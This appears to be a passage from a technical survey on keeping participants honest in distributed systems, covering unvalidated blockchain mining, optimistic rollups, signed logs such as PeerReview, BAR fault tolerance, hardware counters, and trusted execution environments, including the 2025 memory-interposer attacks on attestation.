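
A stricter rule about the format of signatures came into force on 4 July, after 95% of recent blocks had signalled support for it. A small miner that had not upgraded soon produced an invalid block. About half of the network's mining power was building on blocks without fully validating them, and some of those miners extended the invalid block even though they had explicitly signalled that they would enforce the new rule. The invalid branch grew to six blocks over 100 minutes, and a second one the next day reached three blocks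 over 110 minutes. Several large miners lost more than $50,000 in income.

Skipping the check may still have been profitable. Bitcoin produces about 144 blocks a day, so a miner that saves ten seconds on each gains 24 minutes of useful work a day. At that rate, it would recover the 210 minutes lost in both incidents in about nine days. Ten seconds is only a guess within Todd's range, but losses this rare give miners little reason to check.

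The miners' choice also put users of lightweight wallets at risk. These wallets rely on miners to validate blocks, so they could show a payment as confirmed when it was in an invalid block. Bitcoin's developers advised these users to wait for 30 more blocks than usual before trusting a payment.

### Rollups

Rollups process transactions off a blockchain and post the results to it. An optimistic rollup accepts a posted result unless somebody disputes it within a set period, usually a week. Whoever posts the result puts down a stake, and loses it if a validator shows that the result is wrong. One honest validator is enough to protect everyone's money, but as long as every result is correct, validators typically earn nothing for checking.

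Landis (2023), in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, modelled one party that posts results and one validator. In equilibrium, the poster is honest if checking is free, but not if checking has even a small cost. In her example, checking costs 1/24 of the poster's stake, and a successful challenger receives half the stake while the rest is destroyed. The bounty is then 12 times the cost of checking, so by the $k/B$ rule, checking pays only if at least one result in 12 is false.

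The poster also has more to gain than a worker who saves some computing time. A false result could let it steal money held by the rollup, and Landis mentions a theft of $326 million from another blockchain system, by a different method, as a sign of the sums involved. If the theft is worth $z$ and the stake is $s$, random checks deter it only when their probability exceeds

$$\frac{z}{z+s}.$$

For a theft worth 24 times the stake, this is 96%. Random checks would then save very little compared with checking everything.

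Real rollups are safer than these figures suggest. Landis points out that validators may have other reasons to check, such as protecting their own transactions or getting access to the data. She also noted in 2023 that the dilemma was not yet a practical problem, because existing rollups restricted who could post results. According to Anchuri and colleagues, the two largest, Base and Arbitrum, have since opened the validator role to everyone. But validating requires expertise, and on Arbitrum also a stake of at least 3,600 ether, Ethereum's currency, so few people are likely to do it.

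Adding validators can make a system more likely to fail. Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, found that when validators earn money only by catching false claims, everyone randomises in equilibrium rather than following a fixed plan, and the system is least likely to fail with the smallest feasible number of validators. One reason is that validators share the bounty. If ten validators all check and split a bounty of 100, each receives 10 for a false claim. With a checking cost of 1, they would all keep checking only if at least 10% of claims were false.

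### Ways to keep checkers working

Unless cryptographic proofs make checking quick, the designer has to reward checkers even when nobody cheats. Paying two checkers whenever their reports agree has the same weakness as duplicate computation. If each gets 2 for a matching report and checking costs 1, two checkers who report "correct" without looking make 2 each, while honest ones make only 1. Belenkiy and colleagues propose paying a bounty to whoever is right when two contractors disagree. If "correct" is the right report 99% of the time, the bounty has to be at least 100 to make checking worthwhile. If checkers also had to submit a hash of the intermediate results, a bounty slightly above 1 would be enough, because a checker who skipped the work would nearly always submit a wrong report.

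TrueBit, a system for outsourcing computation through Ethereum, occasionally inserts wrong results on purpose so that checkers have something to find. With a checking cost of $k = 1$ and a bounty of $B = 100$, planting errors in slightly more than 1% of jobs makes checking worthwhile even if nobody cheats. Workers then expect every job to be checked, so they have no reason to cheat. The bounties cost the designer about 1 per job, the same as paying for the checking directly, but a checker who skips the work can't collect them.

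Planted errors must be indistinguishable from real cheating. Landis worries that only certain participants, such as those run by the foundation behind a rollup, would plant errors, and that validators would then check only those participants' results. Somebody also has to lose the stake when a validator catches a planted error. She suggests hiding rewards instead, which she calls "Easter eggs", that validators can find only by checking properly. This requires no false results, and an honest poster doesn't lose its stake.

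In an attention test, validators must prove that they have done the computation. Mamageishvili and Felten show that if validators are rewarded for this often enough, they compute every time, which restores a stable equilibrium in which they don't randomise. *Looking for Attention* (2025) uses penalties instead. In its Randomized Attention Test, individual validators receive unpredictable challenges when a new result is posted, and lose money if they answer wrongly or late. The audit condition applies here with the validator in the worker's place. If checking costs 1 and the penalty is 100, a 1% chance of a test is enough. Because each test targets one validator, validators can't rely on others to check.

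These tests still can't establish how many people are checking. An operator can run the computation once and use it to answer for a hundred registered identities. Anchuri and colleagues, who work at Arbitrum's developer, Offchain Labs, calculate how many independent operators a reward can sustain. Let $c$ now be the cost of running a node and $d$ the extra cost of each identity. If the total reward doesn't fall as more identities join, an equilibrium with one identity per operator can have at most

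$$A \;\le\; 1 + \frac{2d}{c}$$

operators. If an identity costs half as much as a node, the limit is two. When identities are cheap, an existing operator can capture more of the reward by registering another one than a newcomer can by setting up a node.

They use this result to compare two schemes that pay for attention. In Proof of Diligence, each identity enters a lottery using a short fingerprint of the computation. Once an operator has the fingerprint, each further entry takes very little work, and the designer can't change that. In TRACE, each identity must prove it knows the whole record of intermediate values. The proof depends on the identity's own key, so an operator must do fresh work for each identity, and the designer can increase that work by lengthening the record.

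Anchuri and colleagues estimate that each TRACE identity on Arbitrum One, the company's main rollup, costs $0.91 an hour at the default record length, which limits the equilibrium to two operators. Making the record 16 times as long raises the limit to 29. The designer could also keep the default length and shrink the total reward once the number of identities passes a target, which would support 30 operators.

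The longer record makes honest operators do more work whose only use is to discourage duplicates. The guarantee is also weaker than the measurements suggest, because the work that an operator provably can't share between identities grows only with the logarithm of the record's length, while an honest prover's work grows in proportion to the length. Neither scheme stops an operator from buying the results of the computation from someone else. TRACE relies on the record being so large that sending it should cost more than the expected reward. Proof of Diligence adds a contract that rewards whistleblowers, which discourages separate operators from sharing their work but has no effect on one operator with many identities.

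## Signed logs and peers who punish misbehaviour

An audit requires a task that can be redone and someone who assigned it. In a file-sharing or routing network, participants mostly exchange messages, and nobody sees all of them. To catch and punish altered clients, participants have to record the messages they send one another, compare the records, and refuse to deal with anyone who broke the rules.

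### What leaves evidence

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) uses a small protocol to show what such records can prove. Each participant has 10 units of some resource, such as storage, and lends them on request. Suppose a lender grants 8 units to one borrower and then 5 to another before the first has returned any. Each borrower sees a normal reply. But the two replies, together with a record that nobody returned any units in between, can prove that the lender wasn't running the specified program.

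It is harder to prove that the lender ignored a request, because the message may have been lost or delayed. A third party also can't tell whether the lender ignored the request or the borrower is lying about having sent it, which Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005) describe as a case of "he said/she said" in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*.

A false statement about something only one participant can see may leave no evidence. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Other participants would need a second station nearby to find out.

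Signed logs also can't reveal a forbidden message between two cheating participants who cover for each other. Haeberlen and colleagues think this matters little in practice, since everyone else sees only correct behaviour. Their argument is less reassuring for auctions, where two bidders with a private deal can lower the price while sending only messages that the protocol allows.

### Logs, witnesses and replay

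In PeerReview, each participant keeps a log of every message it sends and receives. Entry $k$ has a sequence number $s_k$, a type $t_k$ and some content $c_k$, and the participant computes

$$h_k = H(h_{k-1} \,\|\, s_k \,\|\, t_k \,\|\, H(c_k)),$$

where $H$ is a hash function and $\|$ joins strings together. Each hash depends on the one before, so changing an old entry would change every later hash. The sender of a message signs its latest hash and attaches it. The recipient logs the message and returns a signed hash of its own. Each now holds proof of what the other's log contained at that point.

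The lender could still keep two logs, one for each borrower. To detect this, participants forward the signed hashes they receive to the sender's witnesses, a few other participants who check the sender. The witnesses ask the lender for the part of its log from the earliest hash to the latest. If the lender has kept two logs, it can't supply this, because neither log contains every hash it has signed.

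The witnesses then run their own copy of the specified program on the logged inputs and compare its outputs with the recorded ones. As with audits, the program has to be deterministic, so the log also includes clock readings and any random seeds.

If a participant fails to acknowledge a message, the sender gives the message to that participant's witnesses, who pass it on. Until the participant answers, everyone treats it as "suspected" and stops dealing with it. A participant that was offline can clear itself by answering. Witnesses "expose" a participant only when they have proof that anyone can recheck, and exposure is permanent. Haeberlen and colleagues prove that a correct participant is never exposed and never remains suspected forever. They also prove that if a cheat's behaviour affects a correct participant, the others eventually expose or permanently suspect the cheat or an accomplice.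 This second guarantee requires every cheat to have at least one correct witness.

One test of PeerReview used a video-streaming network of 100 clients, each of which had two witnesses and was supposed to pass the video on. Without PeerReview, a free-rider received the whole video and forwarded nothing. With it, a client that refused to forward anything soon stopped receiving the video. A client that forwarded data only when its witnesses challenged it still received most of the video on time, but it had to upload more than an honest client because it also had to answer the challenges.

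The checking takes a lot of computation and bandwidth. When each file server had two witnesses, it handled about a third as many requests as before, because it was also replaying the work of two others. In an e-mail system with five witnesses per machine, average traffic rose from 18 to 80.5 kilobits a second. Haeberlen and colleagues estimate that the e-mail system could grow to only about 130 machines on the home connections of the time if up to 10% of participants may be faulty and every fault must be detected.

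Systems can be much larger if they accept a tiny risk that some misbehaviour will go undetected. If a fraction $\varphi$ of participants is faulty and each participant has $\psi$ randomly chosen witnesses, the chance that all of one participant's witnesses are faulty is about $\varphi^\psi$. With $\varphi = 0.1$ and $\psi = 10$, this is one in ten billion. In a system of 10,000 participants, the chance that at least one has only faulty witnesses is about one in a million.

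### Replaying a whole computer

Adding PeerReview to a program requires access to its source code and a good understanding of how it works. Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues removed this requirement in *Accountable Virtual Machines* (2010). They run the program and its operating system inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose controlling software records messages and unpredictable events, such as the exact moment of a timer interrupt. An auditor with the same starting image can then replay the entire session.

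The audited participant also controls the recording software and could tamper with it. But the other participants hold signed hashes that commit the audited participant to the messages it sent. If the official program could not have sent those messages, the replay will fail whatever the recording contains.

Haeberlen and colleagues tried this on Counterstrike, an online shooting game, after downloading 26 cheats from discussion forums. They judged that an audit would detect all 26, because each had to be installed inside the virtual machine and would make the replay diverge. An audit would detect at least four of them however they were rewritten. One of these gives the player unlimited ammunition, and the official program never fires more rounds than the player has. The researchers ran only four of the 26 cheats, chosen because they worked without a graphics system that the virtual machine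 lacked. The audits caught the cheating player each time and cleared the honest ones.

The game ran at 137 frames a second, 13% slower than the 158 it reached without the virtual machine. Most of the slowdown came from ordinary recording, not from making the log tamper-evident. Network delay rose by about 5 milliseconds, and the compressed log grew by 148 megabytes an hour. Checking a 37-minute log took about 34 minutes, so auditing two opponents takes roughly twice as much computing time as playing the game.

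### What replay misses

The other 22 cheats might escape detection if somebody redesigned them to work from outside the virtual machine. An aimbot, which points the player's weapon at opponents automatically, could run as a separate program that sends fake mouse movements. The log would then look like that of a player with excellent aim. Haeberlen and colleagues also imagine a camera watching the screen and a robot arm typing on the keyboard.

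A bidder's type is also a private input. If the first bidder in the auction with values of 10, 7 and 4 enters 8, the replay will still match. This is harmless if the auction rule is strategyproof. With a large enough penalty, replay deters participants from altering the computation and the messages, and a strategyproof payment rule removes the incentive to lie about types. In a first-price auction, replay would not stop bidders from shading their bids.

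Replay also can't catch behaviour that the specified program allows. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel describe a storage network whose users choose how much space to contribute. If zero is a valid setting, a user who picks it has broken no rule, like the Gnutella users who shared nothing. Similarly, if a bidder's program is allowed to stop searching for better allocations when its machine is busy, the bidder could keep the machine busy on purpose. If the specified program has a bug that lets users install other software, the replay will repeat the installation and report nothing wrong.

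### When everyone else is selfish

PeerReview needs correct witnesses, but it calculates how many are enough by assuming that faults are occasional and scattered. If every participant saves money by skipping its checks, the fraction of faulty participants, $\varphi$, is close to 1 and adding witnesses doesn't help.

Classical Byzantine fault tolerance can also fail when every participant gains by misbehaving. It runs copies of a service on several machines and gives correct results if fewer than a third of them misbehave, however they do so. A service on ten machines can tolerate three faulty ones, but if skipping a step saves each owner some electricity, all ten may skip it. Proofs that consider only selfish participants, on the other hand, don't allow for broken machines.

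Aiyer and colleagues combine the two approaches in the BAR model, which has three kinds of participant. Byzantine participants may do anything, altruistic ones always run the specified program, and rational ones deviate when they benefit. With $n$ participants, their protocol tolerates up to $(n-2)/3$ Byzantine ones even if all the rest are rational, so a group of eleven can include three Byzantine participants and eight rational ones. The eleventh is necessary because the participant that proposes a command has a stake in the outcome of the vote on it, so it can't help finish that vote.

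Many of the protocol's rules prevent selfish participants from exploiting a choice between permitted actions. After a delay, for instance, a machine must send the others either the command it received or a notice that none arrived in time. If the notice were shorter, a selfish owner could save bandwidth by always sending it. Aiyer and colleagues therefore made the notice as long as the longest possible command.

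The protocol doesn't require participants to prove that a neighbour failed to send a message, because each participant stops communicating with that neighbour until the message arrives. Participants also impose extra work, called penance, on anyone they consider late. In tests, the protocol processed 15 requests a second, and a shared backup service built on it could store 100 megabytes in under four minutes.

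The proof assumes that rational participants benefit from the service far more than they lose by taking part. It also assumes they are so cautious that they won't risk skipping even one message, because each expects the Byzantine participants to do whatever would hurt it most. Aiyer and colleagues also count colluders as Byzantine, so if the selfish owners of four of the eleven machines colluded, they would already exceed the limit.

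### Trading pieces of a live video

Li, Clement and colleagues applied the model to live video in *BAR Gossip* (2006). In a gossip protocol, each machine regularly swaps data with a random partner, which spreads the data quickly even when some machines fail. But a selfish user could contact many partners, or only useful ones, and claim to have picked them at random.

In BAR Gossip, a user signs the number of the current round and uses the signature as the seed for a pseudorandom number generator, whose output determines the user's partner for that round. The signature scheme allows only one valid signature per round number, so the user can't keep trying until it gets a partner it likes. Nobody else can predict the choice, but the partner can verify it by repeating the calculation.

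The two then carry out a balanced exchange:

1. The first user sends a hash of the list of pieces it holds. The second sends its own list, and the first then reveals the list behind the hash. Neither can tailor its list to the other's.
2. They agree on an equal trade. If one has ten pieces to offer and the other has five, they swap five each way.
3. Each sends its pieces in encrypted form, with a signed label listing the contents.
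4. They exchange the keys.

A user who falsely claims to have a piece must either back out or sign a false label. The label and the contents prove the misbehaviour, and the broadcaster expels the user. Withholding the key at the end leaves no such proof, so the partner keeps asking for it. Receiving these repeated requests uses more bandwidth than sending the key, so a selfish user is better off sending it. This wouldn't deter a vandal, who doesn't mind wasting bandwidth.

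Users who fall behind have little to trade, so a second procedure lets them receive a larger number of recent pieces than they can send back. They must have at least one older piece that their partner is missing, and they make up the difference with junk data. Junk is larger than real data so that nobody with something useful to send would prefer to send junk.

When all clients were selfish but not colluding, they received over 99% of the video on time. With an ordinary gossip protocol, reliability fell sharply once more than half the clients were selfish. Li and colleagues compared six strategies for the second procedure on 45 machines. A client that followed the protocol missed a piece in 0.48% of rounds, while one that avoided the procedure entirely missed one in 48%. A client that sent junk whenever possible missed one in 0.32%, a difference well within the variation between runs, but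 it used 317 kilobits a second of upload capacity instead of 300.

The results were weaker against vandals and colluding groups. Clients received over 95% of the video when 40% of them colluded, but Li and colleagues call a 93% stream unusable in a simulation where half colluded. When 20% of participants were Byzantine, clients received over 93% of the video, so 20% is probably close to the limit.

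They prove that the balanced exchange is an equilibrium for users who consider one exchange at a time. They have only experimental evidence for the second procedure. The system also isn't fully decentralised, because a trusted auditor holds a copy of every client's private key and decides whom to expel.

### Who reports, and who lies

A PeerReview witness that reports "no problem" without replaying anything avoids most of the work the system requires. PeerReview replays the application but doesn't check whether witnesses do their job. This is another form of the verifier's dilemma. *FullReview* (Diarra, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2014) addresses this vulnerability to selfish participants.

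BAR Gossip avoids much of this burden because a client discovers bad data by trying to watch the video. Reporting it adds no burden either, because the auditor regularly orders random clients to hand over any evidence they have, and a client with none must send a dummy reply of the same size. Ignoring the order counts as misbehaviour.

False accusations are a danger when expulsion benefits the accuser. In the auction, removing the second bidder would cut the first bidder's price from 7 to 4. This gives the first bidder a reason to look for real cheating if expulsion requires proof, but a reason to lie if accusations are enough. Silence leaves no proof, so Aiyer and colleagues make participants shun a silent peer only after $f+1$ others have accused it, where $f$ is the largest number of Byzantine participants the system tolerates. With $f = 3$, this rule stops three vandals from expelling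 anybody, but not four rivals acting together.

Punishing a cheat can also hurt the punisher, because a client that refuses to trade with a fast uploader loses a good source of data. If the specified program requires this refusal, witnesses can detect clients that keep trading with a cheat, but the witnesses then have even more to check.

### When the future is worth enough

Expulsion deters only people who want to stay. Let $v$ be what a participant gains from each round of honest membership, $g$ the extra it gets by cheating in a round, and $p$ the chance that cheating leads to expulsion before the next round. Let $\delta$ be the probability that there is a next round. Future membership is worth $\delta v/(1-\delta)$, so honesty is at least as profitable when

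$$p \cdot \frac{\delta v}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; g.$$

The condition is the same for someone who cheats once and someone who cheats every round until caught. Suppose $v = 1$ and $g = 3$. If $\delta = 0.9$, future membership is worth 9 and the others need to catch a third of the cheating. If $\delta = 0.8$, it is worth 4 and they need to catch three-quarters. If $\delta = 0.7$, it is worth only about 2.3, so even certain expulsion wouldn't deter cheating.

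If participants know which round is last, they all cheat in it because they have nothing to lose. Membership in that round is then worthless, so nobody has a reason to behave in the round before, and so on back to the start. Li and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the broadcast has no predictable end, so their proof may be a poor fit for an event such as a football match. They say that events of known length need more work.

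Expelled participants may also come back under a new name. If rejoining costs $e$, and this is less than membership is worth, the condition becomes

$$p\,\delta\,e \;\ge\; g.$$

When new identities are free, any gain from cheating is worth taking. With $\delta = 0.9$, $g = 3$ and a 50% chance of expulsion, the entry fee must be at least 6.7 to deter cheating. An honest newcomer who expects to stay as long would pay this fee because membership is worth 10 to them in total, but one with $\delta = 0.8$ would not, because it is worth only 5 to them.

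Real-world identities can replace the fee. Free Haven's *The Difficulty of Accountability* argues that when peers rarely change and all know each other, the threat of a permanently bad reputation is often enough. Aiyer and colleagues designed their backup service for groups like this, including 500 students in a dormitory whose university already issues electronic IDs. They explicitly exclude networks that anyone can join. BAR Gossip's prototype allows one identity per Internet address, which is a much weaker barrier.

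Networks open to anyone can ask for a deposit instead of a fee, so that honest participants get their money back when they leave. Blockchains do this with the participants who vote on the order of transactions, but they can penalise misbehaviour only if the evidence identifies the culprits. *Polygraph* (2021) describes a voting protocol for $n$ participants that reaches agreement if fewer than $n/3$ are malicious. If $n/3$ or more are malicious and split the ledger into two conflicting versions, the protocol eventually identifies at least $n/3$ of them. Attaching signed messages to older protocols could also provide this evidence, but the traffic would grow at least as fast as $n^5$.

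With 90 participants and deposits of 100 each, splitting the ledger would cost the culprits at least 3,000. This deters them only if the split is worth less than that to them and their deposits are still locked when the evidence comes out. Somebody also has to confiscate the deposits. A third of the voters can usually block any decision, including one to punish them, so the honest participants may have to agree outside the protocol to continue without the culprits.

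## Trusted hardware and proof of which program is running

Deposits and expulsion punish participants after they misbehave. Trusted hardware works earlier, by letting the others refuse to deal with any machine that isn't running the specified program. If this works perfectly, participant $i$ can choose only what input to give that program. Every altered client is then equivalent to the specified program with a false type, so the condition for a faithful implementation reduces to strategyproofness. In the auction with values of 10, 7 and 4, the first bidder's own machine could safely calculate $V_{N-1}$, because it would have to return 7.

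Trusted hardware could even make honesty a dominant strategy again. The general result that Tanaka and colleagues cite rules this out only when participants can run programs that the mechanism doesn't specify for any type. But the hardware would have to restrict every participant, and an owner can always switch the machine off.

### How a distant machine shows what it is running

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a protected area of a computer that the rest of its software, including the operating system, can't read or change. Many designs also encrypt the protected memory. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, called an enclave, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine.

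Remote attestation lets somebody elsewhere check what is in the protected area. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, outlines the usual procedure. If the first bidder's machine were to calculate the price in an auction, it might go like this:

1. As the auction program loads, the processor computes a hash of its code. Changing a single instruction would change the hash.
2. The program creates a pair of encryption keys inside the protected area. The processor signs a report containing the hash, the public key and a random number that the seller has just sent, which prevents the bidder from reusing an old report. The signing key derives from a secret inside the chip.
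3. The seller checks the signature against certificates from the chip's manufacturer, then compares the hash with that of the approved auction program.
4. If they match, the seller encrypts the other bids with the public key and sends them. Only the program can decrypt them, so the machine's owner can't read them.

An altered client would have a different hash, so it would never receive the bids. A system that pays for computing or storage can likewise withhold payment until the attestation report passes. Kazaa's users could have used such a check to ignore participation levels sent by unofficial clients.

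### Counters that pay for forwarding

Sometimes a designer needs to protect only a small part of the software. *Stimulating Cooperation in Self-Organizing Mobile Ad Hoc Networks* (Buttyán and Hubaux, 2002) considers wireless networks with no base stations, where devices forward one another's packets. If a packet makes five hops on average, a device uses about 80% of its transmission energy on other people's packets, so its owner can save a lot of battery by switching forwarding off. Most owners couldn't alter their devices themselves, but Buttyán and Hubaux expected criminal organisations to sell altered ones on a large scale.

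One proposal for networks whose devices forward each other's packets adds a small security module, similar to a phone's SIM card, to each device. Its designers thought it unrealistic to make the whole device tamper-resistant. The module keeps a count of the device's credits. Sending one's own packet uses one credit for each device on the way to its destination, and forwarding someone else's earns one credit. The module blocks any packet that its owner doesn't have enough credits to send.

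Suppose the battery has enough energy for $B$ packets, the counter starts at $C$, and each of the owner's packets costs $N$ credits. If the owner sends $x$ packets, the device has energy to forward $B - x$, so the credits are sufficient when

$$Nx \;\le\; C + (B - x), \qquad\text{or}\qquad x \;\le\; \frac{B+C}{N+1}.$$

With $B = 100{,}000$, $C = 100$ and $N = 5$, the owner can send at most 16,683 packets of their own and must forward about 83,317 to do so. Without the counter, a selfish owner would forward nothing and send 100,000.

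Participants don't benefit from altering the parts of their device outside the module. When a device forwards a packet, the next device's module records the credit and later transfers it to the forwarder, so pretending to forward earns nothing. A packet that bypasses the sender's module lacks a valid header, so other devices can't earn credit by forwarding it.

Buttyán and Hubaux simulated 100 moving devices. Ninety followed one forwarding rule, while the other ten tried three different ones. The ten lost the fewest of their own packets when they always forwarded, whichever rule the majority used. This result is encouraging, but the simulation compared only three rules and doesn't prove an equilibrium.

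The scheme can also disadvantage honest owners. Someone at the edge of the network may receive only three packets to forward for each one they want to send. If sending a packet takes five credits, they can send only about 60% of their own packets, even if they forward everything. A cheat could also build a device with two modules and bounce packets between them to earn credits without transmitting anything. This is harder because the modules choose the routes, and the cheat has to buy a second module. Buttyán and Hubaux left open whether the credits would be worth the expense.

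### A counter that prevents contradictory statements

*TrInc* (Levin, Douceur and colleagues, 2009) uses a counter to stop participants from telling different people different things. Its device, which can plug into a USB port, contains little more than a counter and a secret key. To send a message, a participant gives the device a hash of the message and a higher counter value. The device signs the hash together with the old and new values, then raises the counter to the new value. The counter never goes down, so the device can't sign two different messages for the same value.

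The lender in the PeerReview example promised 8 units to one borrower and 5 to another by keeping two logs. With TrInc, each log entry needs its own counter value. Once the device has signed the loan of 8 as entry 12, it won't sign a different entry 12 for the second log. Witnesses then no longer need to compare hashes with one another, so their traffic grows in proportion to the number of witnesses instead of its square. Voting protocols can also use fewer machines. Earlier research had shown that if participants can't contradict themselves, a group can tolerate three arbitrarily faulty members with seven machines instead of ten.

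A BitTorrent client that hides some of its pieces contradicts itself, because it has already acknowledged those pieces to the peers that sent them. Levin and colleagues make the trusted device's counter equal to the number of pieces the client has received. After each piece, the client uses the device to sign its full list of pieces and the name of the latest one.

If a client signed only its list of pieces, it could still under-report what it has. Suppose it receives piece A from one neighbour and acknowledges it with a list containing only A. It then receives B and C from two others and sends both a list containing only B and C, signed with a counter value of 2. Each sender sees its own piece on the list, but the client has acknowledged three pieces and never listed more than two. If each signed statement must also name the latest piece, B and C need separate signatures, and the counter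 has to reach 3.

In a test of TrInc with 23 downloaders, a client that hid pieces took 27% longer than the others on average. It got 73% of its pieces from the original publisher, compared with an average of 11% for the others, so it would have done worse if the publisher had also refused to serve it. Levin and colleagues simulated a fast device for the test because their smart card took 0.1 to 0.23 seconds to sign each statement. TrInc doesn't stop a newcomer from taking one free piece from every neighbour.

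### What attestation leaves open

The owner still supplies the program's inputs, and neither attestation nor replay can detect false ones. For example, an attested weather station will report strong wind if its owner points a fan at it.

The owner also controls the machine's power and network connection. A bidder whose machine relays bids could disconnect it so that some are lost, although encryption would prevent the bidder from choosing them by size. The owner could also gain by restarting the program. Suppose it runs a first-price auction and shows the owner that a bid of 9 would win. The owner could cut the connection before the result goes out, restore an earlier copy of the program's memory and try 8, then 7.50, until a bid fails. A counter like TrInc's can prevent this if every run uses up a value, because the old copy would no longer match the counter.

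A matching hash shows which program has loaded, but the approved program may have bugs, and the people who approved it may not know what it does. Google publishes the compiled firmware for its protected virtual machines but not the source code, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a survey whose author works at Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses TEEs. Customers can confirm that they have Google's firmware, but they would have to reverse-engineer it to find out what it does.

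Everyone also has to trust the manufacturer, since anybody with its certification keys could make a false report look genuine. The survey's author believes that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root secrets of the chips they sell, and that a government could order them to hand these over. The author admits this is speculation.

### Locking out legitimate changes

A check that accepts only approved hashes also excludes honest changes. Anyone who fixes a bug, adapts the client for a screen reader or writes a faster one from scratch would need permission from whoever keeps the list, which might be a company with a competing product. If BitTorrent had required attestation from the start, it could have kept out BitThief, but it would also have kept out the proportional-share client, which gave other users a better reason to upload.

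Designers usually protect only the part of the program that users could gain from tampering with. Users of both counter designs can rewrite everything outside the module. A BitTorrent client with TrInc can have any interface and divide its bandwidth in any way, as long as it truthfully reports which pieces it has. An auction could protect the price calculation and let bidders write their own software for deciding what to bid.

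This answer is convincing for a counter but less so when cheating involves the code that people most want to improve. BitTyrant gained its advantage by dividing bandwidth more cleverly. To stop it, a designer would have to require approval for the code that divides bandwidth, which is the same code that the proportional-share client changed. The designer could approve several clients or leave the decision to an independent body, but somebody could still refuse approval.

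### When the participant owns the machine

Attestation is least reliable when the participant has the machine at home and can open it. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, point out that manufacturers designed server TEEs for data centres, where the operator provides physical security. Yet many applications use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator. Open blockchain networks, for example, often let a machine join from anywhere if it has a valid attestation. Their developers argued that physical attacks required a laboratory and expensive equipment, and earlier research put the cost at around $170,000.

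In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks that cost far less. Each uses an interposer, a small device that sits between a server's memory module and its slot.

Battering RAM, an attack developed by a team at KU Leuven, affects SGX and SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory. The team estimates that the device costs less than 50 euros, and The Hacker News (2025) reported that an attacker could use it to corrupt protected memory or replay old contents. WireTap and TEE.fail each needed about $1,000 of equipment or less, and both reveal secret keys, including the keys that sign attestation reports.

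| Attack | Memory | Systems affected | Equipment cost | Guarantees that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | SGX, SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Secrecy and integrity of protected memory |
| WireTap | DDR4 | SGX | About $1,000 | Secrecy, and attestation |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Secrecy, and attestation on Intel machines |

Losing an attestation key is especially serious for a mechanism. In the auction, the first bidder could use a stolen key to send the seller a valid-looking report for the approved program while running an altered client that calculates a price of 4. Updates would not have helped, because Chuang and colleagues took keys from Intel machines with the highest trust status.

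The researchers showed that WireTap affected four deployed blockchain networks: Phala, Secret, Crust and IntegriTEE. Crust's participants store data and have to prove that they have it. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers used an extracted key and a modified enclave to fake those proofs. The trusted hardware was supposed to prevent this kind of free-riding with an altered client.

TEE.fail showed that a dishonest operator of BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions and handles millions of dollars a month, could have traded ahead of users without detection. The researchers also broke the protection of applications built with Phala's dstack software, including one that served a language model. They passed off an attestation from an NVIDIA processor in another computer as their own and ran the workload without protection.

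Flashbots, which develops BuilderNet, replied that the researchers had tested a non-production copy in a lab. The live system already restricted who could operate a machine. Phala (2025) told customers they remained protected, but acknowledged that attestation alone doesn't prove where a program runs. Secret Labs said no data or funds were at risk.

The chip makers don't plan to fix the problem in existing chips. Intel's notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that its products don't protect against physical attacks of this kind. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for offering no mitigation. The chips are vulnerable because they always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, and Intel has told the researchers that a microcode update can't change this. An older version of SGX for personal computers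 varied the encryption with every write and resisted such attacks. But it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, compared with a terabyte on servers, and Intel discontinued it partly because of its performance. Sakurai concludes that waiting for a hardware fix was unrealistic as of 2026.

Some owners may not need an interposer. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors.

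### Proving who has the machine

Networks have responded mainly by restricting who can join. The survey by Ritual's engineer found that every network that published a response either already had controls beyond attestation or added them, and none said it would stay open to anyone with a valid report. Secret, for example, lets machines in Microsoft's cloud join without manual approval, because Microsoft's signature shows that they are there. Other machines must be on an approved list or be approved by a vote.

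New tools make such checks easier. With Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements, a machine's owner signs a certificate containing the machine's unique identifier, which others can match against the attestation report. The survey described the tooling as unreleased, but by September 2026 Sakurai reported that Intel was shipping it with its attestation software. Sakurai's TEE Anchor applies the idea to Intel, AMD and Arm chips and adds about 5 milliseconds to each check on Intel machines. The organisation can also revoke a certificate without waiting for the manufacturer. Another project, Proof of Cloud, relies on people who inspect the hardware and vouch for its location, which is hard to do for large numbers of machines.

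Proof of who owns the machine is useful only if the owner has nothing to gain by opening it. If the first bidder owns it, the certificate shows only that the person with access is the one who would benefit. The bidder could rent a machine in a data centre instead, but the seller would then rely on the data centre for part of the trusted centre's job, because the seller would have to trust it not to accept a share of the 3 that a false price would save.

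### Comparing the cost of an attack with the gain

Let $K$ be the cost of breaking one device, $g$ the gain to each participant who can use the result, and $n$ the number of such participants. Breaking the device pays when

$$n g > K.$$

One skilled person can do the work for many others, as with an altered client, but here the designer can partly control $n$ through the choice of keys.

If the key is useful only to one owner, $n$ is 1. An owner who spends $1,000 to break a forwarding module and saves $20 a year in battery costs would need 50 years to recover the money, so even fairly weak hardware would be good enough. BuilderNet handles sums far larger than $1,000, so fairly weak hardware would not be enough there.

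An extracted attestation key can make $n$ much larger. Suppose each fake storage machine earns $5 a month. One machine would take 200 months to pay for a $1,000 attack, but 100 machines using the same key would take two months. Sakurai notes that the manufacturer's certificates tie each key to the chip it came from. A network could admit only one participant per chip, which would bring $n$ back to 1 unless the attacker broke more chips. That rule would also exclude honest participants who share a server. Revoking the key also helps, but only after someone discovers the theft.

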